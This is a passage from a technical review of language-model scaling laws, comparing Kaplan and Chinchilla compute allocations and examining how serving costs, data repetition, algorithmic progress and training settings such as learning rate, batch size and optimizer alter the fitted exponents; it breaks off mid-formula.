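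At 10²¹ FLOP, the same calculation gives a multiplier of only 1.1, so the benefit of switching to Chinchilla's allocation grows with scale. The 3.4 multiplier is approximate because Kaplan's plan for the larger budget has just over 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the corrected fit excluded runs below 0.4.

### Serving costs favor smaller models

Chinchilla's optimum ignores the cost of using a model after training, which is about 2N operations for every token the model reads or writes. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss that a developer wants and looked for the N and D that minimize total compute,

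6ND + 2N × D_inf,

where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime. Including D_inf rules out a closed-form solution, so they solved for N and D numerically.

In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. The unrounded Chinchilla coefficients give the following totals for that model and for a 7-billion-parameter model with the same predicted loss.

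| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.62 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 48 | 190 |
| Training compute (10²² FLOP) | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Serving compute (10²² FLOP) | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Total (10²² FLOP) | 10.0 | 8.4 |

The smaller model takes 16% more compute to train but reduces total compute by about a sixth. It uses 1.2 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations per token served, which offsets the extra training after roughly 640 billion tokens. With less demand, the best plan stays close to Chinchilla's. For example, to match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and serve 100 billion tokens, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18% more text. A developer who wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens can reduce total compute by 28% with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained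 on 2.84 times as much text.

The calculation requires forecasting demand before training starts. It also assumes that a smaller model with the same loss would receive as many requests as a larger one, although its faster responses might attract more.

Loss might also stop falling when a small model trains for very long. Sardana and colleagues checked this by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones showed no plateau at up to 1,000. But the gains were smaller than predicted by formulas fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model might therefore need more than 1.33 trillion tokens to match the larger one, which would reduce the saving.

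Developers of open models have moved well past 20 tokens per parameter, as their published sizes and token counts show.

| Model | Year | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 | 2 | 29 |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 | 15 | 214 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 | 15 | 1,875 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 active of 671 | 14.8 | 400 |
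| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 active of about 1,000 | 15.5 | 484 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 33 | 36 | 1,100 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The table divides training tokens by active parameters because those determine the compute per token. Dividing by all the parameters would give about 22 tokens per parameter for DeepSeek-V3 and 15 for Kimi K2. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 comes from models that use every parameter for every token, so neither way of counting parameters gives a ratio directly comparable with it.

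The Llama 3 family suggests how developers use the laws. Meta chose the largest model's size to be roughly compute-optimal, then trained the smaller models on about as much text, which is far more than is compute-optimal for their size. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes frontier models as trained at up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. It gives reinforcement learning as another reason to train smaller models on more text, because a model generates a lot of text during that stage and a smaller model needs less compute to generate it.

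### When text runs short

Both scaling laws assume that new text is always available. By Approach 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens to be compute-optimal. Approach 3 as originally published gives 1,425 trillion, so a projection to this size depends heavily on which fit is used.

The rate at which D must grow is a more immediate problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If the best D grows as the square root of compute, it doubles every year. Web text grows roughly linearly, according to Common Crawl statistics cited in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025).

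The simplest remedy for a shortage of training text is to repeat it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for 1,500 epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on 178 billion tokens of unrepeated text.

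They replaced D in Chinchilla's formula with an effective number of tokens,

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and sixteen are worth 10.5. No amount of repetition is worth more than sixteen. They applied a similar formula to parameters beyond the number that would be optimal for U tokens, and found that extra parameters lost their value faster than extra passes.

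This implies that a developer short of text should add passes over the data somewhat faster than parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's law recommended, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss.

Their formula can't describe a loss that rises, although their own runs showed that too many passes eventually make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, keep repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the loss is

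L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N / U.

The last term grows with every extra pass, and grows faster when the model is large or the dataset is small. A fuller version with four fitted constants makes each pass more harmful than the one before. It fits runs with many passes much better and leads to the opposite advice, which is to train a larger model for fewer passes at high compute.

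They tested this by training the model that each law recommends. The results below are for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Lovelace and colleagues found the same ordering in two other settings. They attribute the conflict with the earlier advice to a methodological choice in Muennighoff's analysis. For small runs, their evidence is stronger because they compared all three laws directly. But their largest test used less than 1/400 of the compute of Muennighoff's, so it's unclear which advice holds for a model with tens of billions of parameters.

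Changing the training recipe can also make extra passes over the data less harmful. Raising the weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports further gains from combining weight decay with masking, which hides part of the input.

If text is limited and compute is plentiful enough, training several models may be better than training one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes training models that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the data, then averaging their outputs. This can give a lower loss than one model with the same total number of parameters.

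### From predicted loss to predicted ability

A fitted law also lets a developer estimate the loss of a large run before paying for it. But customers and policymakers care about what a model can do, which is less regularly related to loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in capability. They compared it to economic growth, where smooth growth in the total does not show which technologies are behind it.

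Meta forecast benchmark scores for Llama 3 in two steps. It first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the log-probability of a benchmark's correct answers, using only the small models from its sweep. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from that log-probability to accuracy. The small models alone could not determine the upper part of the curve, so Meta added the larger Llama 2 models, even though these had different training data and a different tokenizer. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the forecast extended over almost four orders of magnitude in compute and was only slightly too low.

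This is a good result, but it depended on having models that could already score well on the benchmark, and a developer has none for tasks that every existing model fails. In the experiments by Sardana and colleagues, average benchmark performance followed loss closely, but small models scored near chance on many individual tasks, so their scores were little help in predicting later improvement.

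Benchmark scores can also change with little change in general ability. When Meta experimented with ending its 8-billion-parameter model's training on practice problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model's score on the test rose by 24%. The gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. Beren Millidge makes a related point in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers filled Qwen3's training data with synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, while Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Llama 2 would probably predict old forum posts better, though few people need a model to do that. Which of the two has the lower loss could therefore depend on the text used to measure it.

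The laws also cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces successful attempts. Reasoning models also use more compute per question because they write out long chains of intermediate steps. N, D and pretraining loss don't account for this additional compute or its effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute but made answers much more expensive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that developers publish too little about compute after pretraining to establish a reliable trend. A forecast based on Chinchilla's formula alone therefore probably underestimates how fast capabilities improve.

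### Algorithmic progress as a compute multiplier

Long-range forecasts must also account for better methods. Forecasters usually express all improvements as a single multiplier on physical compute. The product, called effective compute, replaces C in the scaling law.

The standard estimate of the multiplier comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with results on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then altered Chinchilla's formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

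N_eff = N × e^(n × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(d × (Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the rates of progress. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d. In the paper's preferred model, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months when physical compute is held fixed, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

A doubling every 8.4 months is a 2.7-fold increase per year. If physical compute also grows 4.1-fold that year, effective compute grows 11-fold. By the corrected Chinchilla fit, that would remove about 35% of the reducible loss.

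Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. They warned against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally. No pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they noted that some innovations may help only at large scale.

Versions of the model in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time predicted held-out results almost as well as the version with a fixed exponent and a growing multiplier. The historical data are therefore not enough to tell whether better methods save a constant share of compute or make loss fall faster as compute grows.

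The method also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Epoch AI describes a critique by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower as a result. Nor can the method separate better algorithms from better data. Patel and Han tested these separately by training small models with recipes and datasets from different years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, data improvements between 2019 and 2025 had a multiplier of 12.0, and recipe improvements had a multiplier of 3.7. They measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets are not comparable. They suspect that larger models benefit less from careful filtering, so the balance may differ at the frontier.

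Their results also show that multiplying separate estimates can overstate the total improvement. The two figures multiply to 44, but the combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

Agreement between published estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that put the halving time of compute between six and eight months. It argues that they measure different things, since two concern the compute needed to train a model and the third concerns the compute needed to run one. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, guesses that training methods and data now improve about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Forecasts based on the two ends of that interval would differ greatly after only a few years.

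### A multiplier that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time, including the activation function, position encoding, normalization, learning-rate schedule and optimizer. Most changes accounted for less than a 2-fold gain. All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain together, although multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7-fold. Even after adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, tokenizers and data, the total was about 76-fold.

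They then compared how LSTMs and transformers scale. They subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and found that the remaining, reducible loss fell faster with compute for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got the following breakdown.

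| Change | Multiplier | Grows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352 | Yes |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Yes |
| Other changes combined | 2.6 | No |
| Total | About 3,360 | |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefit grows with compute account for 88% of the total gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, so a forecaster who applied a constant multiplier of several thousand to a small developer's budget would greatly overestimate what that developer could train.

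The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. If each year's mixture-of-experts transformer uses more compute than the last, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even when nobody invents anything new. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of about 2, so the same series shows no progress against that baseline.

The main weakness is the extrapolation from small LSTMs, which had at most 20.5 million parameters. Epoch AI puts their training compute below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude less than the budget in the table. Researchers have also spent far less effort on learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The two large changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. The figure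 of 3.7 for Chinchilla's allocation also looks high, since the calculation used above for Gopher's budget gives about 1.5 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2 to 4 is for the larger frontier models of 2024.

The same experiments partly support a constant multiplier. A modern transformer and one without the main improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same loss exponent. Switching between Adam and plain gradient descent also left the exponent nearly unchanged. The evidence against a constant multiplier therefore comes from a change of architecture and a change of allocation, much less from the smaller improvements developers make every year.

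The distinction matters most for forecasts about AI systems that improve AI. They often assume that capability is proportional to algorithmic quality times training compute, so better algorithms could drive rapid progress on a fixed number of processors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this model misspecified and describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then have little effect until developers built more computers. The paper calls the evidence against the proportional model conclusive, which is too strong for a result that depends on extrapolating from such small LSTMs.

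## What both studies held constant and how it could change their results

A fitted scaling law holds only for the training recipe behind it, and Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams set most of that recipe by rules of thumb. Tuning a recipe takes a lot of compute. Schaipp (2026) reports in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that a later sweep of just the learning rate and batch size took nearly a million hours on H800 processors. A better recipe would leave the exponents in both studies unchanged if it helped every run by the same factor, but if it helped large and small runs by different factors, the exponents are partly a product of the recipe.

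### What each team fixed

| Choice | Kaplan | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam, or Adafactor above 1 billion parameters | Not named in the appendix on the scaling runs |
| Peak learning rate | A formula that falls with N | 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest models, 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest |
| Schedule | 3,000 warmup steps, then cosine decay to zero | Cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, matched to the run |
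| Batch size | 524,288 tokens in most runs | "Well-tested heuristics" |

Kaplan and colleagues trained their largest models with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory, because they would not otherwise fit. Those models are at the end of the fitted line, where they have the most influence on its slope, so any difference in quality between the two optimizers would have changed the slope.

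Their rule of thumb for the learning rate was

η ≈ 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × ln N.

Kaplan's formula for the learning rate gives 0.0013 for a model with a million parameters and 0.00035 for one with a billion. It reaches zero at about 12 billion parameters, so it could not have been used for the much larger GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the formula broke down above 10 billion parameters and expected that it could be improved.

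Kaplan et al. also concluded that the choice of learning rate schedule was "mostly irrelevant", provided that the learning rates summed over the run were large enough and the schedule had a warmup and a final decay to near zero. They tested this on a model with 3 million parameters, where the loss differed by about 0.05 nats between repeated runs by chance. Their formula predicts a loss of about 3.7 nats for a model of that size, and by their compute law, lowering that loss by 0.05 nats would take about 30% more compute. A single pair of runs could easily have missed an effect of that size.

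The team acknowledged these limits in the paper's list of caveats. They had tuned learning rates, but might have neglected another setting that has an important effect on scaling, such as the momentum or the scale of the initial weights. They had not tuned dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, as model and dataset size changed. They also suspected that short runs could use higher learning rates than runs that continue almost to convergence, but had not tried it. This omission matters for their main result, because they advised stopping well before convergence.

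Hoffmann and colleagues named the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size, the optimizer and the ratio of width to depth as important choices, but relied on earlier work and heuristics for all of them except the schedule. They tested the schedule's length and how far the learning rate should decay. Decaying to zero worked about as well as decaying to a tenth of the peak, and decaying only to a fifth was clearly worse.

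Hoffmann and colleagues' peak learning rate falls by a factor of 1.6 between their smallest and largest models. The tuned rates that Porian and colleagues found fall roughly as N^(−1/3), which would mean a factor of six over the same range. Learning rates don't transfer exactly between codebases, but it seems unlikely that Hoffmann's suited the smallest and largest models equally well.

### Adam, AdamW and the comparison with Gopher

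DeepMind trained Gopher with Adam but switched to AdamW for Chinchilla because it gave a lower loss and better results after fine-tuning. In comparisons on models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW did better by the end of training, whatever the learning-rate schedule. A third comparison, at 680 million parameters, also tested the higher-precision copy of the weights that DeepMind kept while training Chinchilla, and the full Chinchilla setup clearly beat Gopher's. The paper plots these results but does not convert them into a compute multiplier.

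AdamW overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through the cosine schedule, so comparing the runs before that point would have wrongly favored Adam.

Chinchilla's margin over Gopher therefore reflects both a new allocation and a new training recipe. The corrected fit can be used to estimate roughly how much each contributed. It predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a gap of 0.026 nats from size and data alone. If the formula describes Gopher's recipe, and the changes made each of Chinchilla's tokens as useful as 1.4 tokens under the old recipe, Chinchilla's loss would fall by another 0.009 nats, a quarter of the combined gap. The new recipe would have to make each token as useful as about three old ones to contribute as much as the allocation did, so the optimizer probably explains some of Chinchilla's margin but not most of it.

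### A recipe that gets more from each token

The same idea can be made exact. Say that a new recipe has a data multiplier of ρ if training on D tokens with it gives the loss that the old recipe would reach on ρD tokens. Its scaling law is

L = E + A / N^α + B / (ρD)^β.

This is the old formula with B replaced by B / ρ^β. The values of E, A, α and β do not change.

At any model size N, a developer using the old recipe needs ρ times as many tokens to match the new one, which takes 6N × ρD = ρC compute. The lowest loss the new recipe can reach with compute C is therefore the lowest the old one can reach with ρC, so the compute multiplier is exactly ρ at every budget.

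The best allocation does change. At budget C, the best model under the new recipe is the one that would have been best under the old recipe at budget ρC. Since the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)),

N_new = N_old × ρ^(β/(α+β))

D_new = D_old / ρ^(β/(α+β)).

The number of tokens per parameter falls by a factor of ρ^(2β/(α+β)). With α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658 from the corrected fit, the exponent is 1.03, so the ratio falls by a factor of about ρ. When a training recipe gets more out of each token, the best model for a given compute budget has more parameters and trains on fewer tokens.

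An improvement, perhaps an architectural change, could instead make each parameter more useful, so that N parameters have the effect of σN. The compute multiplier is then σ, by the same argument, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by a factor of σ^(2α/(α+β)), which is again close to σ. The table applies a multiplier of 1.4 to the corrected fit at Gopher's budget.

| | Old recipe | Each token worth 1.4 | Each parameter worth 1.4 |
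|---|---|---|---|
| Best parameters (billions) | 72 | 86 | 61 |
| Best tokens (trillions) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Tokens per parameter | 18 | 13 | 26 |
| Compute multiplier | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The two improvements give identical curves of loss against compute, and only a search over model sizes can distinguish them. If one recipe had both improvements, their shifts in the ratio would almost cancel, and the compute multiplier would be 1.4 × 1.4, or 1.96.

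Ignoring the shift wastes little compute when the multiplier is this small. A developer who adopted the recipe with ρ = 1.4 but kept the old model size of 72 billion parameters would waste about 1% of the compute. With ρ = 2, the waste would be between 4% and 5%.

### A gain that changes with scale

ρ may not be constant. Suppose a team fixes settings that suit small runs, and the recipe's efficiency with data halves for every thousandfold increase in D. The effective amount of data then grows as D^0.9 instead of D. Fitting those runs gives a β of 0.329 instead of the 0.366 that well-tuned runs would give, and the exponent for the best N drops from 0.51 to 0.49. The error would not be visible in the fitted line, because the mis-tuned runs also follow a power law.

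Settings that suit only large runs have the opposite effect, and Kaplan's long warmup and large batch were of this kind.

The difference between a constant gain and a growing one is easy to underrate, because the two can look the same over the range of an ordinary experiment. Take Kaplan's compute law, where loss falls as C^−0.050, and a new recipe that raises the exponent to 0.055. If the two curves cross at C₀, the old recipe matches the new one when it has C′, where

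(C′ / C₀)^0.050 = (C / C₀)^0.055.

The compute multiplier C′ / C is therefore (C / C₀)^0.1. The next table sets it against a constant multiplier of 1.4.

| Compute relative to C₀ | Constant multiplier | Exponent of 0.055 instead of 0.050 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The steeper curve overtakes the constant gain once compute has grown 29-fold. The multipliers depend only on the ratio of the exponents, so they stay the same if the exponent for the reducible loss rises by a tenth, from 0.178 to 0.196.

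Such a small change in slope is hard to distinguish from noise. After a tenfold increase in compute, the two curves in this example differ by 1.1% of the loss, or 0.03 nats at a loss of 3. Kaplan's team put the variation between random seeds at about 0.02 nats. An experiment needs either a wide range of scales or many repeated runs to detect the change.

Comparing recipes also requires good tuning at every scale. If the old recipe's settings get steadily worse as runs grow, a new recipe with a constant advantage will appear to have a growing one. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) describes tuning at each pair of N and D as key to an accurate fit, because Chinchilla's formula can't predict the loss of a badly configured run. How much this matters depends on how far the best settings move with scale and how much missing them raises the loss.

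### Learning rate

In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the usual assumption that the best learning rate is a power law in N and D. They trained models with 22 million to 707 million parameters on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens, using AdamW with every other setting fixed. The power law held over short ranges, but at larger scales the best learning rate was higher than the small runs implied.

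To predict the best learning rate for training the largest model on 100 billion tokens, they extrapolated from runs of the same model on 5 billion and 8 billion tokens. The predicted rate was too low and raised the loss by 0.0066 nats. Making up for even this small increase would have taken 17% more compute. With longer trial runs, which used 38% of the target run's compute, making up for the error would have taken only about 1% more.

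Yang and colleagues trace the curvature to the length of the weight vectors. Normalization layers make a transformer's output largely insensitive to that length, so the effect of a step depends on its size relative to the weights. At low learning rates the length settles slowly, and a long run needs a somewhat higher rate to get through this phase. When they extrapolated the relative step size instead of the learning rate, the 17% penalty shrank to 1.2%.

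The best learning rate depends on run length as well as model size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best rate for a model with 208 million parameters was proportional to the number of training tokens to the power of −0.32, and the paper cites an earlier study that found the same exponent for AdamW. With that exponent, the best rate falls by a factor of 2.4 when the number of tokens grows 16-fold. Hoffmann's longest run at each model size in Approach 1 was 16 times as long as the shortest, but Hoffmann's paper describes peak rates that depend only on model size. If the exponent applies to those runs, no single peak rate could have been best for all four runs at a given model size.

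The exponent may not be universal. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that the best learning rate hardly depended on the number of tokens, though its models made many passes over small datasets. The best settings can also depend on the text used for testing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes fitted laws for the learning rate and batch size of a mixture-of-experts model, and reports that a different validation set substantially changed the predicted optimum.

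Developers of large models now scale these settings deliberately. *Universal scaling law* (2026) describes the series of runs behind Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which ends with a model with 80 billion active parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens. The peak learning rate is proportional to training length to the power of −0.573. Model size grows in step with training length, so the exponent combines the effects of both. Weight decay also changes, to keep the product of learning rate, weight decay and training length constant.

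### Batch size

Schaipp's law splits the data term in two. With a batch of M tokens and K steps, so that D = MK, the loss is

L = E + A / N^α + B / M^β + F / K^γ.

For a given D, a larger batch lowers the third term but raises the fourth, because the run then has fewer steps. The best batch size grows as D^(γ/(β+γ)) and doesn't depend on N. If every run uses its best batch size, the last two terms combine into a single power of D, with exponent βγ/(β+γ), and the formula has the same form as Chinchilla's.

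Under this law, using the same batch size for every run changes the fitted data exponent, not just the coefficients. The third term becomes a constant, which a Chinchilla-style fit would wrongly include in the irreducible loss, and the data exponent becomes γ. In Schaipp's main fit, the best batch size grows as D^0.566, so γ is 2.3 times the exponent for well-chosen batch sizes. The larger exponent does not mean a better recipe, because the loss levels off at a higher value.

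The same fit gives a best batch size of about 200,000 tokens for a run of 5 billion tokens and 2.8 million for a run of 500 billion, which is the range of Hoffmann's runs. Extrapolated further, it gives 2.1 million for Gopher and 5 million for Chinchilla. DeepMind instead used the larger batch for Gopher, increasing it from 3 million tokens to 6 million during training, and increased Chinchilla's from 1.5 million to 3 million.

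These figures depend on the accuracy of the fit, which puts the irreducible loss close to zero. That can't be right for language. A second set of runs gave quite different values for E, A and α. Schaipp suspects that the training setups caused the difference, perhaps because one of them changed Adam's β₂ for its larger models. Published exponents for the best batch size also range from 0.38 to 0.69.

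The lower figure comes from *Power Lines*, in which Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) also found that the best batch size depends on D and not on N. They found the same for the critical batch size, which Kaplan's team had tied to the loss. Their tests on a 610-million-parameter model, trained at 20 tokens per parameter, show how much a poor choice of batch size harms training.

| Batch (sequences) | Loss, standard weight decay | Loss, tuned weight decay |
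|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.579 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 1,008 | 2.599 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.637 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

With standard settings, a batch four times too large or too small raises the loss by about 0.03 nats. That is several times the increase that Yang and colleagues equated to 17% of compute, although the compute equivalent to a given increase differs for each model. Tuning the weight decay removes about half of the increase when the batch is too small and much less when it is too large.

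### Weight decay

AdamW's weights behave roughly like a running average of recent updates, because weight decay gradually erases the old ones. The average covers about 1 / (ηλ) steps. As a fraction of the whole run, that is

τ = B / (ηλD),

where B is now the batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best τ is about 1 when a model trains on one token per parameter, and that it falls roughly as the square root of D / N. The rule held for test runs with up to a thousand times the compute of the smaller runs behind it.

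Most developers keep λ at 0.1. If the learning rate and batch size also stay fixed, τ falls in inverse proportion to D, which is faster than it should. With a hundred times more data, τ should fall tenfold but falls a hundredfold. This tuning error grows with scale, so it can change the fitted exponent.

Tuning the weight decay has a small measured effect, at least for small models. For a model with 111 million parameters trained at 200 tokens per parameter, it lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805. Tuning matters more when data is repeated. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8, eight times the usual value, at a fixed ratio of parameters to tokens.

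### Data quality

Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger datasets to help only if the text was good, and called this speculation. When they varied the source of the text, the allocation exponent barely changed, but they didn't compare better and worse versions of the same source.

The derivation above shows why better text can't act only as a multiplier on the amount of data, D. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data improvements between 2019 and 2025. If that gain were a multiplier on D, the best ratio would have dropped from about 20 tokens per parameter to fewer than 2. Meta's sweep for Llama 3, on a carefully chosen data mix, gave 41 tokens per parameter. Better data probably changes several constants at once, including E, and an improvement on benchmarks need not match the improvement in loss.

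### Model shape and the Gemstones models

Kaplan's team found that the model's shape changed the loss by only a few percent, and they treated this as negligible. But according to their own compute law, lowering the loss by 3% takes 1.8 times as much compute.

McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, varied model shape and training settings to see how the recommended allocation changed. They trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, from 3 to 80 layers deep, on 350 billion tokens each. The main runs used AdamW with a constant learning rate after warmup. They then repeated the first 100 billion tokens at half the learning rate. Separately, they took checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens and trained each for a short extra period while lowering the learning rate to zero, which is called a cooldown.

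They fitted the results with versions of Chinchilla's Approaches 1 and 3. Their models vary in both width and depth, so many are never the best at any budget. For Approach 1, they therefore used only the points on the lower convex hull of the loss curves. The table gives the exponent for the best N.

| Runs in the fit | Approach 1 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs, all checkpoints | 0.458 | 0.697 |
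| Main runs, up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Main runs, beyond 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| With cooldown | 0.597 | 0.699 |

McLeish and colleagues compare each change with the fit to all checkpoints. The second row is a fairer baseline because the runs with altered settings also stopped at around 100 billion tokens. Compared with that row, halving the learning rate changes the exponent by 0.014 in Approach 1 and 0.025 in Approach 3. The cooldown changes it by almost nothing in Approach 3 but by 0.098 in Approach 1, which is enough to double the model size recommended after a thousandfold increase in compute.

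The cooldown result is hard to trust. Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay hardly affected the allocation, and Approach 3 also shows little effect here. Each model had only ten cooled checkpoints, so the convex hull may depend on very few points.

Choices about the analysis changed the exponent more than the learning rate did. The two approaches give exponents that differ by 0.2 on the same runs, and dropping the early checkpoints raises the Approach 1 exponent to 0.8. In another test, McLeish and colleagues picked five of their models that resembled five of Hoffmann's and matched the token counts. Refitting Hoffmann's data using only Hoffmann's five models raised the exponent from 0.51 to 0.61.

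Model shape also affects efficiency. Deeper models reached a lower loss and did better on benchmarks than wider ones for the same number of operations, but wider models did better for the same number of GPU hours because the team's software ran them faster. Splitting the work between processors differently could change the ranking by GPU hours.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that differences in the formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions. Many of the papers also leave out details needed to reproduce their work.

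## The view that a better optimizer saves a constant share of compute

Critics say that Kaplan and Hoffmann barely varied the optimizer. One reply is that varying it more would hardly have changed their exponents. On this view, the data and the architecture determine how fast loss falls with scale, and a better optimizer only lowers the curve. A developer who switches to a better optimizer might need half as much compute to reach the same loss, whether the run is small or large.

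The reasoning behind Chinchilla's formula offers some support for this view. It treats E and A / N^α as independent of training, so an optimizer can affect only the data term, B / D^β. The convex theory behind that term gives every gradient method the same limit on how fast loss can fall as data increases, and the methods differ by a constant factor. Language models improve more slowly than this limit allows, so the limit doesn't rule out an optimizer that changes β.

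The older comparisons of Adam with plain gradient descent, by Hestness and colleagues and by Gundlach and colleagues, also support this view, since the exponents were almost identical for the two optimizers.

If the view is right, Chinchilla's framework still applies with a new coefficient. For example, if an optimizer makes each token as useful as two were before, B in the corrected fit falls from 2,085 to 1,618 and the other four constants stay the same. The best model for Gopher's compute budget then has 103 billion parameters instead of 72 billion, and trains on 0.93 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. A laboratory could measure the new coefficient with small runs and keep its old exponents.

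### A twofold saving with Muon

Most of the recent evidence concerns Muon, which takes similar-sized steps in the strong and weak directions of a weight matrix. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares it with AdamW on models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters excluding embeddings. The models were trained at Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, on 22 to 26 tokens per parameter.

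Liu and colleagues searched a grid of settings for AdamW and used the best ones for Muon as well. A typical entry of a Muon update has size 1/√max(rows, columns), which shrinks as matrices grow, while AdamW's entries are usually around 0.2 to 0.4. To reuse AdamW's settings, they first had to multiply Muon's update by 0.2 × √max(rows, columns) so that its size matched AdamW's.

With C in PF-days, the fitted laws were

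AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^−0.054

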